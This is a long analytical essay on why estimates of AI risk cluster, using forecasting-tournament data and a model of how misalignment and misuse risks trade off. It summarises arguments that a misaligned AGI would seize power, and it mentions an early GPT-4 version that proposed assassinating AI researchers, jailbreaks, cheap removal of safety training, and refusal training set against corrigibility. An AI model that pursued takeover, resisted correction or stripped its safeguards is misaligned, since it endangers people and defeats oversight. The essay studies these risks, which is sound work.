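The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something by whether it feels good or bad. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, studied why people who see a technology as risky usually see little benefit in it. In reality, high risk and high benefit often go together, since people have little reason to keep a technology that is dangerous and useless. Time pressure strengthened people's tendency to judge riskier technologies as less beneficial. In a second experiment, people read about either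 the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

People who judged AI by whether they liked it would expect little good from it if they expected much harm. Beliefs about capability should instead lead people to expect more good as well as more harm, since more powerful systems could do more of both. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The AI experts were also much more worried about extinction. In the later experiment, the worried group was more confident than the sceptics that human wellbeing would be high if AI didn't wipe people out. Dislike of AI alone would not produce these answers, but a tendency to make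 dramatic predictions might.

Loyalty to a group can also make opinions line up. In *Party over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students a generous or a strict welfare policy and told them which party supported it. The students tended to back the policy their own party supported, whether it was generous or strict, and denied that the party had influenced them.

The conditions for something similar exist among people who study AI risk. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about human extinction is common. In the later experiment, staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists recommended the worried participants. Researchers also asked what would most change people's minds by 2030. For the worried group, one of the best answers was AI alignment researchers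 changing their minds. For the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, it was superforecasters changing theirs. Neither group would be swayed as much by the other's experts.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who ran the experiment, think this is more likely to be trust than conformity, because people would assume that peers whose reasoning they respect had learned something important. Trust could still produce uniform estimates without a shared premise if members adopted their group's figure for each risk separately. One tournament expert based forecasts on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Groups may also differ in knowledge. Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. If loyalty were the cause, people's estimates would follow their group's even when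 their own capability forecasts differed from the group's.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports two further signs that people's reasoning about AI risk doesn't rest only on evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events would soon expose their mistakes. They also overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers interpret this as people looking for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of embarrassment. But people who expected slow progress now and very rapid progress later would also make extreme forecasts only for the long term.

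How people use probability scales may matter even more. The institute asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then showed the same people the true probabilities of some rare events. The medians fell by factors of 600,000 and 750,000, to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

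These people had learned nothing new about AI, but both estimates moved by almost the same factor. Some seem to have used whatever number was available to mean "very unlikely", because when the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the new lowest one. Well-informed people can do this too. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

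In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, because they had considered the question before or were used to probabilities. Another reader replied that "less" could still mean a lot when the effect is this large. If these groups' estimates shift even tenfold, two people who agree about AI could give estimates as far apart as those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

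### The argument from clustered beliefs

In *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer points out that you can often predict someone's view on abortion or welfare from their view on gun control, though the questions have little to do with one another. He argues that we wouldn't expect opinions to cluster like this if people formed each one by weighing the evidence. He concludes that people often choose political beliefs for other reasons, such as fitting in with a group or building a flattering image of themselves.

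Hrishikesh Joshi (2020) argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* that committed partisans should doubt that their own side is always right. If a partisan is right to take their party's side on every question, their party must be reliable on many unrelated subjects, and the other party, which takes the opposite side each time, must be reliably wrong. Ignorance can't explain the other party's errors, because people who guessed would be right about half the time. Joshi finds no plausible psychological explanation for a large group being wrong about so many separate things.

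The argument also applies to AI. If the people who rate misuse, misalignment and structural risk high are right on all three, the people who rate them low have made three mistakes in the same direction. Unless those mistakes have a common source, both camps should suspect that something other than evidence explains why their estimates are uniform.

A shared premise would be that source. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions. Their chance of being right on all ten is less than 3%. But if all ten answers follow from one premise, and they have a 70% chance of being right about it, they have a 70% chance of being right on all ten and a 30% chance of being wrong on all ten. Someone who expects too little of AI could therefore underestimate every risk without being unusually foolish. This defence also means that the estimates no longer support one another,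 since a mistake about the premise would make them all wrong.

A defender must do more than point to a premise that *could* link the estimates, because people can invent one for almost any set of opinions. Each risk must depend on the premise. People must disagree about the premise enough to produce the gaps between their estimates, and those gaps must shrink when they assume the same thing about it. They must also have reasons for the premise other than the conclusions it supports. For example, someone might decide that AI is dangerous and then come to expect rapid progress, perhaps because the danger would otherwise seem remote. That expectation would link their estimates but wouldn't justify any of them.

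Joshi's argument also gives a reason to check whether either camp is unreliable on questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero. These results don't support the idea that one camp is reliably wrong, though accuracy on short-term questions about test scores and energy prices may be weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

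The two groups did make different errors about AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. But the experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts may generally expect faster technological change, which would also affect their forecasts of AI capability.

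### Three tests, in order

Researchers can first compare people's risk estimates under the same assumed level of AI capability. If gaps remain, they can compare estimates of a control risk that AI shouldn't affect. A person whose high estimates come from general worry will rate the control high too. Finally, they can compare the size of the gaps across risks, since beliefs about capability should move some estimates much more than others.

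| Cause | Gap when people assume the same capability | Estimates of asteroid risk | Where the gaps are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability beliefs | Disappears | Same | Risks that rise most steeply with capability |
| Confidence in institutions | Remains | Same | Risks that depend most on rules and cooperation |
| Risk sensitivity | Remains | Differ | Similar for every risk |
| Affect heuristic | Remains | Same | AI risks of all kinds, including discrimination |
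| Group loyalty | Remains | Same, unless the group has a view | Risks the group discusses most |
| Habits with probability scales | Remains | Differ | Rare events with no familiar frequency |

No single test separates all six. For instance, the first test rules out neither confidence in institutions nor group loyalty, and neither affects estimates of asteroid risk. Nuclear war is a useful second control for telling them apart, because people who distrust institutions should rate its risk high, while people who are only loyal to a group focused on AI need not. Asking about benefits would help identify the affect heuristic.

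### What the 2022 tournament found

After the tournament, the researchers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that under this assumption their median estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The gap between the groups narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, a reduction of only about 18% on a logarithmic scale.

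A different assumption closed half the gap, more than the first did. When the researchers asked participants to suppose that world output had grown by more than 15% in a year by 2070, the medians were 1% and 3%. This scenario specifies AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities, so it may also remove disagreement about deployment and regulation. Only 23 experts answered, and the wording of the extinction question changed slightly, so the share of the gap closed in each test is imprecise. Still, the first test leaves much of the gap for other causes to explain.

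Every participant also estimated risks unrelated to AI. For each risk, the table compares superforecasters' and specialists' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. "Natural causes" covers events such as asteroid strikes and solar flares, but not diseases.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
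| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% | 6.8 |
| Natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

Karger had thought that experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. The agreement on natural causes persuaded him that they weren't more worried about every risk. It is good evidence against a habit of giving high estimates whatever the question. But it is weaker evidence against risk sensitivity, because scientists have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and anyone who looks up the same figure will give roughly the same answer, however anxious they are. A general tendency would affect estimates most where no such figure exists, as with AI and nuclear war.

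The similar ratios for AI and nuclear war don't show that the people who worried most about AI also worried most about nuclear war. AI experts gave the 3% estimate, and nuclear experts gave the 0.5% estimate. The figures could simply reflect that people who worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. If the same people had given both estimates, the similar ratios would count against the capability explanation, since beliefs about AI should hardly make people seven times as worried about nuclear weapons.

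To check whether people have a general tendency to give high or low estimates, we need the same individuals' estimates for different risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that these were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The announcement includes no coefficients, so we can't tell how strongly estimates of different AI risks would still be correlated after accounting for this general tendency. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe and extinction. Beliefs about AI alone would not obviously produce either result.

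Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they think regulation works. Either belief would affect their estimates of several risks, which could justify the correlation. We can't tell from the tournament whether this explanation is right, because risk sensitivity would produce the same correlation.

One person's estimates can also show a pattern that general worry would not produce. Hadshar compares the estimates of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century in Ord's book with the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction. Ord's 10% for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, and his 3.3% for engineered diseases is 330 times theirs. His 0.1% for nuclear war is only 1.4 times theirs, and his 0.01% for natural causes is 2.3 times theirs. Ord's definition is broader because it includes any permanent destruction of humanity's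 potential, and this probably inflates his AI figure most. Even so, the largest gaps are for the two risks that depend most on future technology. If Ord were just generally worried, he would probably have rated nuclear war higher too.

### How to read a high control correlation

Suppose a survey finds that people with high estimates of AI risk also give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Beliefs about AI capability would then be an incomplete explanation, unless they also affect those other estimates, and they might. Someone who expects rapid AI progress has reason to expect more nuclear crises if, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, AI can track a rival's missiles. Rodriguez and Karger discussed the reverse connection, in which a war between major powers sets off a race to build AI and so increases the risk from engineered diseases. The question about biological risk may not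 be a control at all, because people who expect AI to help attackers should give a higher estimate.

A person's beliefs about AI progress may have little effect on their estimates of other risks. When the institute's 2026 panel imagined rapid progress instead of slow, its median estimate of the risk from everything except AI stayed at about 5%. If that holds for most people, differences in beliefs about AI capability could not produce a strong correlation between estimates of AI risk and other risks. But the panelists may have counted a nuclear war caused by AI as an AI catastrophe, which would hide the effect.

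Natural pandemics make a better control than nuclear war. Capable AI could speed up vaccine development, so people who expect rapid AI progress should, if anything, give lower estimates of natural pandemic risk. General worry and distrust of health authorities would both raise those estimates. A positive correlation between estimates of AI risk and natural pandemic risk would therefore be hard to explain by beliefs about AI capability.

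A researcher could also remove AI from the question by asking for the risk of nuclear war in a world where AI never improves beyond its present level. Or they could follow Karger's suggestion and ask how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which future AI can't have influenced. To test whether people habitually give high or low probabilities, the best controls are rare events with known frequencies. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

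With a good control, a researcher can estimate how much of the bundling a general tendency explains. Suppose estimates of misuse and misalignment risk correlate at 0.6. If each correlates at 0.7 with estimates of the control risk, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22, so most of the bundling comes from whatever the AI risks share with the control. If each correlates at 0.2 with the control, the partial correlation is about 0.58, and almost all of the bundling is specific to AI.

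In the first case, the researcher would still need to know whether the shared factor was a bias. Someone who had studied past crises and concluded that governments behave recklessly would have good reason to give high estimates for the Cold War, natural pandemics and AI. The researcher could detect a mere tendency to rate every risk high by using asteroid strikes and deaths from lightning as controls, because reckless governments don't make either more common.

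## Test misalignment against misuse with capability held fixed

If capability beliefs caused all the bundling, estimates of misalignment and misuse risk would be unrelated among people who expect the same AI capability. Some philosophers give reasons to expect the two estimates to move in opposite directions. A system that ignores its developers' wishes might seize power for itself, while a system that does what people want could help them seize it. So of two people who expect the same capability, the one who expects alignment to be easier has a reason to give a lower estimate for misalignment and a higher one for misuse.

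### Takeover by a system or by its controllers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung work through this argument for artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of thinking. They assume that such a system would have some goals and enough power to dominate humanity.

Their case about misalignment relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things help with almost any goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would be useful to a system whether its goal was to prove theorems or sell shoes. If it could easily take control of the world, it would have a reason to do so, even if it had nothing against people.

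Critics reply that moderate power might serve a system's goals as well as total power, and that trying to take over has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a goal like "maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight", has no limit in time or space, so more resources always help. They also think a vastly superior system would find a takeover easy. Critics also object that AGI might follow a jumble of learned habits instead of pursuing goals consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect any true AGI to be able to plan, but they consider the argument credible, not proven. They also accept that a misaligned system with limited goals, or one that runs on habits, may be less likely to seize power.

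The misuse half of the argument builds on a 2023 paper by the philosopher Simon Friederich. A fully aligned AGI, in his sense, tries to do whatever its operators want, so a small group could use it to subjugate everyone else. People who plan a coup today need soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or warn the government. An obedient AGI could do the work of those soldiers and officials. A misaligned AGI would be poorly suited to a coup because its operators could not rely on it to carry out a plan with many steps.

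Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is probably a tradeoff between misalignment risk and misuse risk. They don't think the tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment", and they describe several conditions under which it would weaken or disappear.

### Why better alignment need not mean more misuse

Whether an aligned system can be misused depends on whose goals it serves. If it serves only a company's directors, they can use it against everyone else. If it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody left for it to sacrifice, and the argument from the meaning of "alignment" fails. The problem is harder to escape in practice, because someone who obtains the system can often retrain it. A thief could do this to a system that at first served everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour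 that developers instilled in today's models.

Alignment also comes in degrees. Engineers might make a system reliable enough that it never tries to take over, but not reliable enough to carry out a dictator's long and complicated plan. Partial alignment could also leave both risks in place, since the system could still seize power and a single successful misuse of it could be catastrophic.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a related problem, the "dangerous valley". A company has little reason to release a system that constantly goes wrong. If alignment improves somewhat, releasing the system may become profitable for the company while remaining too risky for society, which bears most of the harm from an accident. In that range, progress on alignment could increase the risks from both misalignment and misuse. The negative link applies more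 clearly when comparing poorly aligned systems with very well aligned ones, with both already in use.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its controllers' current goals but doesn't adopt new ones if the controllers' goals change, while a dynamically aligned system does. Suppose a company trains a system to run its business lawfully, and a new chief executive later wants to use it to spy on politicians. The dynamically aligned system would help, while the statically aligned one would be a bad tool for this. But static alignment would also stop a well-meaning executive from correcting a goal that turned out to be harmful, so the company would again be reducing misuse risk by accepting more misalignment risk.

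Finally, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an AGI that was determined not to help with a coup would probably be good at resisting. Developers can also try to make a model refuse their own requests. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and part of it appears in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). The constitution counts a global takeover by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes, alongside a takeover by AI. If training can make a system act on that view under pressure, better alignment would reduce both risks.

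Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that we can count on refusal training, because it works only as long as the people in charge want it and nobody else removes it. A government could force a company to take it out. Refusal training also conflicts with corrigibility, a property many safety researchers want, which means that a system doesn't resist being corrected or retrained. A corrigible system is safer if its goals are wrong, but a usurper could "correct" it too. Similarly, making systems less able to act on their own lowers the risk that they will pursue their own aims, but it also takes away their ability to resist a bad instruction.

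### What current techniques do to misuse

Today's main alignment techniques have people or another model compare a model's answers, then train it to give the preferred kind more often. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including criminals. Harmlessness is meant to offset this, but jailbreaks and further training can defeat it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that had never learned to be helpful or honest would be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training.

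Whether alignment work increases misuse depends partly on which behaviour the training rewards. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users and only later to be harmless. A tester of the early version, which OpenAI never intended to release, pretended to be a radical opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names and reasons. Training on feedback first increased the danger from users and then reduced it.

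Representation engineering changes how a model behaves by altering its internal activity. Researchers find patterns associated with, for example, honesty, and insert or strengthen them. The same method can make a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it, unless someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Jailbreaking requires only ordinary access to the model.

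Some safety work seems to avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile input. If it succeeded, jailbreaks would stop working without anyone gaining a new way to give the model bad goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend AI control, which aims to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. They recommend looking for methods that prevent takeovers without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system's goals.

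They review only a few techniques, don't estimate any effect sizes, and admit that their conclusion is speculative. Their main reason is still plausible. A model with no alignment training would be so unpredictable that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, so the worst kinds of misuse must require some alignment.

The philosopher Inchul Yum went further and argued that progress on alignment would probably do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a draft reply, accepts that there may be a tradeoff but rejects Yum's conclusion. He says we should compare a world that adopts an alignment method with one in which AI research continues without it. Many of the harms on Yum's list would occur in both. Mass surveillance, for instance, depends on advances in computer vision that don't require solving alignment. Yum also left a misalignment catastrophe off his list,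 although preventing one is the main purpose of alignment.

Misalignment risk and misuse risk could be negatively linked even if Yum is wrong, since alignment could raise misuse risk a little while lowering misalignment risk a lot. But Kirk-Giannini's example suggests that alignment has little effect on misuse risk for harms that people can already cause with existing tools. The effect should be largest for harms that require an AI system to carry out long plans without supervision.

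### The bad principal problem

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to an agent. Guest and colleagues use the term for the person or organisation that an AI system is aligned with, and they call the danger that this principal wants to do harm the "bad principal problem". They define alignment as doing what the *developer* intends. By this definition, a better-aligned chatbot is more likely to refuse a customer who wants to build a bioweapon, because the developer doesn't want it to help. But if the developer intends harm, better alignment makes the system more effective at causing it.

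So "misuse" combines harms that alignment affects in opposite ways. If alignment is easy, misuse by customers should fall and misuse by whoever controls the system should rise. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them because the developer published them, can become a new principal. Guest and colleagues cite research finding that, in 2023, removing most of the safety training from a language model with available weights cost only a few hundred dollars. They therefore recommend guarding the weights of the most powerful models and preventing malicious groups from getting enough computing power to train their own.

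Governments already use alignment methods to serve their own interests. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same technique to stop models from explaining how to make a bomb. Ball and Hackemann also note that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and that Grok's tone changed soon afterwards.

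These cases show that bad principals exist and that alignment methods work for them, which is more than the argument about AGI can show. But censorship is far less severe than a global dictatorship, and governments censored the internet before they had language models, so these cases are better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large.

### Defences that work against both

Richard Ngo questions whether misuse and misalignment are worth separating. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, he points out that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to do something on their own. What happens next may look the same as if the system had decided to do it by itself.

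The defences overlap too. Companies need to monitor users to catch misuse and models to catch misalignment, and can use many of the same tools for both. Finding out whether a model is hiding its real aims resembles finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change the model's behaviour. One AI might send another a message that makes it misbehave, much as a human does in a jailbreak. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly treats misaligned agents as a new kind of insider risk, the category in which companies normally put dishonest employees.

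Ngo proposes thinking in terms of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately. We often don't need to know who is in charge of it, and he thinks its size matters more, because the best policy can change completely with the size of the threat. If you fear that terrorists will make biological weapons, you may want companies to keep their models' weights secret. If you fear that states will make them, you may want open models, since the states will have AI anyway and open models help defenders.

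Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree with part of this. They expect that reducing the pressure to race, requiring outside assessments before release and making companies liable for harm would lower both risks. They also think social measures will rarely reduce one risk while increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights may be an exception, because it lets more people misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

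Not every project called alignment helps with every danger, though. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes making AI do its tasks reliably, making it good for society and preventing it from taking over. Filtering a model's training data may help prevent both a takeover and harm to society without making the model much less reliable. Stopping a model from inventing facts makes it more reliable and reduces misinformation, but people who fear a takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent. Jha and colleagues found no published argument that the three aims mostly support one another.

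Ngo's case for shared defences is convincing, but a person's estimates for misalignment and misuse still move in opposite directions when their view of alignment difficulty changes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that some misaligned coalition, led by either an AI or humans, will take over if AI progress is rapid. If alignment is hard, they assign 20 of those percentage points to a coalition led by an AI and 5 to one led by humans. If alignment is easy, they expect the reverse. The total stays at 25% either way, so Ngo's category is useful for deciding how much to spend on monitoring.

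Defences that protect against both misalignment and misuse would affect a survey's results. People who agree about capability and alignment difficulty may still disagree about how well companies will monitor their systems, and those who expect better monitoring would give lower estimates of both risks. With capability held fixed, the correlation between the two estimates therefore depends on whether people disagree more about alignment difficulty or about defences.

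### How a positive correlation can hide a negative link

A simple model can show how estimates of misalignment and misuse could rise and fall together across the population even if alignment difficulty pushes them apart. Let C be how capable a person expects AI to become and D how hard they expect alignment to be, both measured from the average person's view. Suppose that

log(misalignment risk) = aC + bD

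log(misuse risk) = cC − dD

where a, b, c and d are positive numbers. (Here c is only a coefficient, not a capability level as in the earlier formula.) The minus sign is the negative link. The equations leave out the constants that set the average risks, because they don't affect correlations.

Using invented numbers and natural logarithms, let a = 1.5, b = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 0.5. Someone whose C is one unit above average gives a misalignment estimate about 4.5 times the average person's and a misuse estimate about 2.2 times the average person's. Someone whose D is one unit above average gives a misalignment estimate about 2.7 times the average person's, but a misuse estimate only about 0.6 times the average person's. The model is reasonable only for fairly small risks, because it allows probabilities above 100%.

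Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It is positive if people who are above average on one tend to be above average on the other. If C and D are uncorrelated across people, the covariance of the two log risks is

ac Var(C) − bd Var(D)

where Var means variance. Disagreement about capability adds to the covariance, and disagreement about alignment difficulty subtracts from it. If both variances are 1, the covariance is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The log risks themselves have variances of 3.25 and 0.89, so the correlation is

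0.7 ÷ √(3.25 × 0.89) ≈ +0.41

Suppose a researcher surveys people who have similar capability forecasts, so that Var(C) is 0.2, but who disagree about alignment as much as before. The covariance is then 0.24 − 0.5 = −0.26, and the correlation is about −0.35.

| Variance of capability beliefs | Correlation between log misalignment and log misuse risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.41 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 |
| 0.2 | −0.35 |
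| 0 | −1 |

The correlation changes sign when Var(C) is about 0.42. Each person's estimates depend on capability and alignment difficulty in the same way in every row, and only the amount of disagreement about capability changes. The correlation is −1 in the final row because people then disagree only about alignment difficulty, though a real survey would never find a perfect correlation.

C and D may also be correlated. Someone who expects AI to far surpass humans may also expect alignment to be harder, since people struggle to supervise a system they can't understand. This correlation adds the term (bc − ad) × Cov(C, D) to the covariance. With these coefficients, bc is 0.8 and ad is 0.75, so the extra term is tiny. The correlation between the log risks rises from 0.41 to about 0.48 if C and D have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.45 if they have a correlation of −0.5. With other coefficients,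 the extra term could be large, and either positive or negative.

A correlation between C and D makes the effect of capability beliefs harder to measure. If the correlation is 0.5, people who are one unit higher on C are on average half a unit higher on D. Their log misuse estimate is higher by only 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, so a researcher who ignored D would underestimate how much capability beliefs affect misuse estimates. If C and D were almost perfectly correlated, hardly anyone would agree about capability and disagree about alignment, and a survey could not separate the effects of the two beliefs.

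The model also leaves out other factors that might affect both risks, such as confidence in defences or a general tendency to worry. Suppose one such factor, unrelated to C and D, has a variance of 0.5 and adds equally to both log risks. Among people with similar capability forecasts, the correlation between the risks would rise from −0.35 to about +0.18. The negative link would be as strong as before, but a researcher who looked only at the two risk estimates would miss it. The correlation between expected alignment difficulty and the log misuse estimate would still be about −0.53.

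### Ask people how hard they expect alignment to be

The practical test is to find people with similar capability forecasts and check whether those who expect alignment to be easy rate the risk of misuse higher. The surveys by Field, MIT and the Forecasting Research Institute do not report this comparison, and perhaps nobody has made it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses speakers' reasoning about AI risk, offers a hint of this pattern. Eight speakers held that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from the people who use them. This is the low-misalignment, high-misuse position that the negative link predicts. But the speakers gave reasons rather than probabilities, and someone who calls misuse the "real" danger can still give it a lower rating than someone who fears both. Their argument also doesn't show how capable they expected AI to be.

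A survey could test this by asking everyone to assume the rapid scenario, then asking how likely developers are to make AI of that kind reliably do what they intend. The question should avoid using the word "alignment" on its own. As Jha and colleagues show, some respondents would think of a chatbot that follows instructions and others of a superhuman system that doesn't try to take over, and a person could reasonably call one easy and the other nearly impossible.

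The survey should ask separately about misuse by customers, by thieves who obtain the weights, and by the company or government that controls the system. If the bad principal problem is real, people who expect alignment to be easy should give higher estimates for misuse by controllers and lower ones for misuse by customers. If the survey asked only one question about misuse, these opposite differences could cancel out. The prediction for thieves is less clear, because easy alignment would make a stolen system easier to redirect but might also help defenders. Guest and colleagues suggest that AI could find and repair software vulnerabilities before attackers use them.

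If the true correlation were about −0.35, a hundred people would be enough to distinguish it from zero, provided they all answered about the same capability level. Comparing only people whose own capability forecasts matched would take a much larger survey.

A positive result would be harder to interpret. If people who expect alignment to be easy also give low estimates for misuse by controllers, they might have a substantive reason, such as believing that refusal training will work even against a government, or they might just be optimistic about everything. Asking them to explain their estimates, and to estimate a control risk such as natural pandemics, would help distinguish these explanations.

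### When both estimates can be high

A negative link doesn't oblige anyone to rate one risk high and the other low. Recall forecaster B, whose conditional risks under rapid progress were 15% for misalignment and 8% for misuse. B might think there is an even chance that alignment will turn out to be hard and give these invented conditional risks:

| If progress is rapid and alignment is | Misalignment catastrophe | Misuse catastrophe |
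|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28% | 4% |
| Easy | 2% | 12% |
| Average, with even odds | 15% | 8% |

B accepts that whatever lowers one risk raises the other, but still has good reason to put both well above A's overall estimates of 1.32% and 1.85%. B rates both risks high because B expects rapid progress and doesn't know how hard alignment is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it remains unclear whether existing misalignment research will be enough as systems become more capable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes a leader at one of the companies admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". That doesn't show that alignment is hard, since engineers may yet find a reliable method, but it makes confidence that alignment is either hard or easy difficult to defend.

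Uncertainty can't justify every pair of high estimates. Someone who accepts the conditional risks in the table and estimates misalignment risk at 25% must be about 88% confident that alignment is hard. Their misuse estimate should then be about 5%. If they say 12%, they need different conditional risks and a reason for them.

The existence of many AI systems could supply one. The tradeoff is sharpest for a single system, which can't both obey its users and rebel against them. Suppose ten developers build comparable systems and each has an 80% chance of aligning its own, independently of the others. The chance that at least one system is misaligned is about 89%, and at least one will almost certainly be aligned. If each developer's chance falls to 50%, both probabilities are about 99.9%. Misuse and misalignment could then both be serious dangers whether alignment is fairly easy or fairly hard.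 But developers use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together, which would restore some of the tradeoff.

The two dangers may also come at different times. Misalignment risk could be highest while engineers are still learning to align very capable systems, and fall once they know how. The risk of someone misusing an aligned system lasts as long as such systems exist, because their controllers can change their minds or lose control of them to someone worse. A person who expects a difficult decade followed by a century of obedient AI could rate both risks high for the century but misuse much lower for the next ten years.

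An interviewer can check whether a person with two high estimates has taken the tradeoff into account by asking for both estimates again under two assumptions. The first is that engineers have found a reliable way to align AI, and the second is that they have failed. B's misalignment estimate would change from 15% to 2% under the first assumption and 28% under the second, while B's misuse estimate would change from 8% to 12% under the first and 4% under the second. Someone whose misuse estimate doesn't change should be able to explain why, perhaps by saying that they expect many developers or mainly fear misuse by customers. If they can't, their misuse estimate probably doesn't depend on any view about alignment.

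## Find the other pairs that pull against each other

Beliefs about alignment difficulty can push two risk estimates in opposite directions, but other beliefs can too. People also disagree about who will have access to powerful AI, and whatever keeps it from terrorists may leave it with a few people whom nobody can resist. Some catastrophes rule each other out, because only one event can be the first to end human control. Harm from unreliable systems and harm from very capable ones also move in opposite directions as capability varies, but this link disappears when we hold capability fixed.

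### Access for many people or for a few

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The threat of punishment would not have saved the cities, because some people would destroy one whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would be at least 8,000 people today.

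He estimates that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take thousands of such people to ruin civilisation or just one, and halving their number helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the number needed were equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 8,000 on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it lay between 4,000 and 8,000 would be about 8%.

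Society would therefore have to stop nearly all of them. Sometimes it can do this by restricting access. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people could not buy their own synthesis machines. But nobody can restrict glass and batteries. For those, he describes a system where everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

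Bostrom calls the danger of building such a surveillance system "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone worse may later take control of it. A world government strong enough to make every state comply would likewise be a single point of failure. He doesn't conclude that anyone should build either. He says a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might even make totalitarianism less likely, if it pre-empted a hastier one begun in a crisis.

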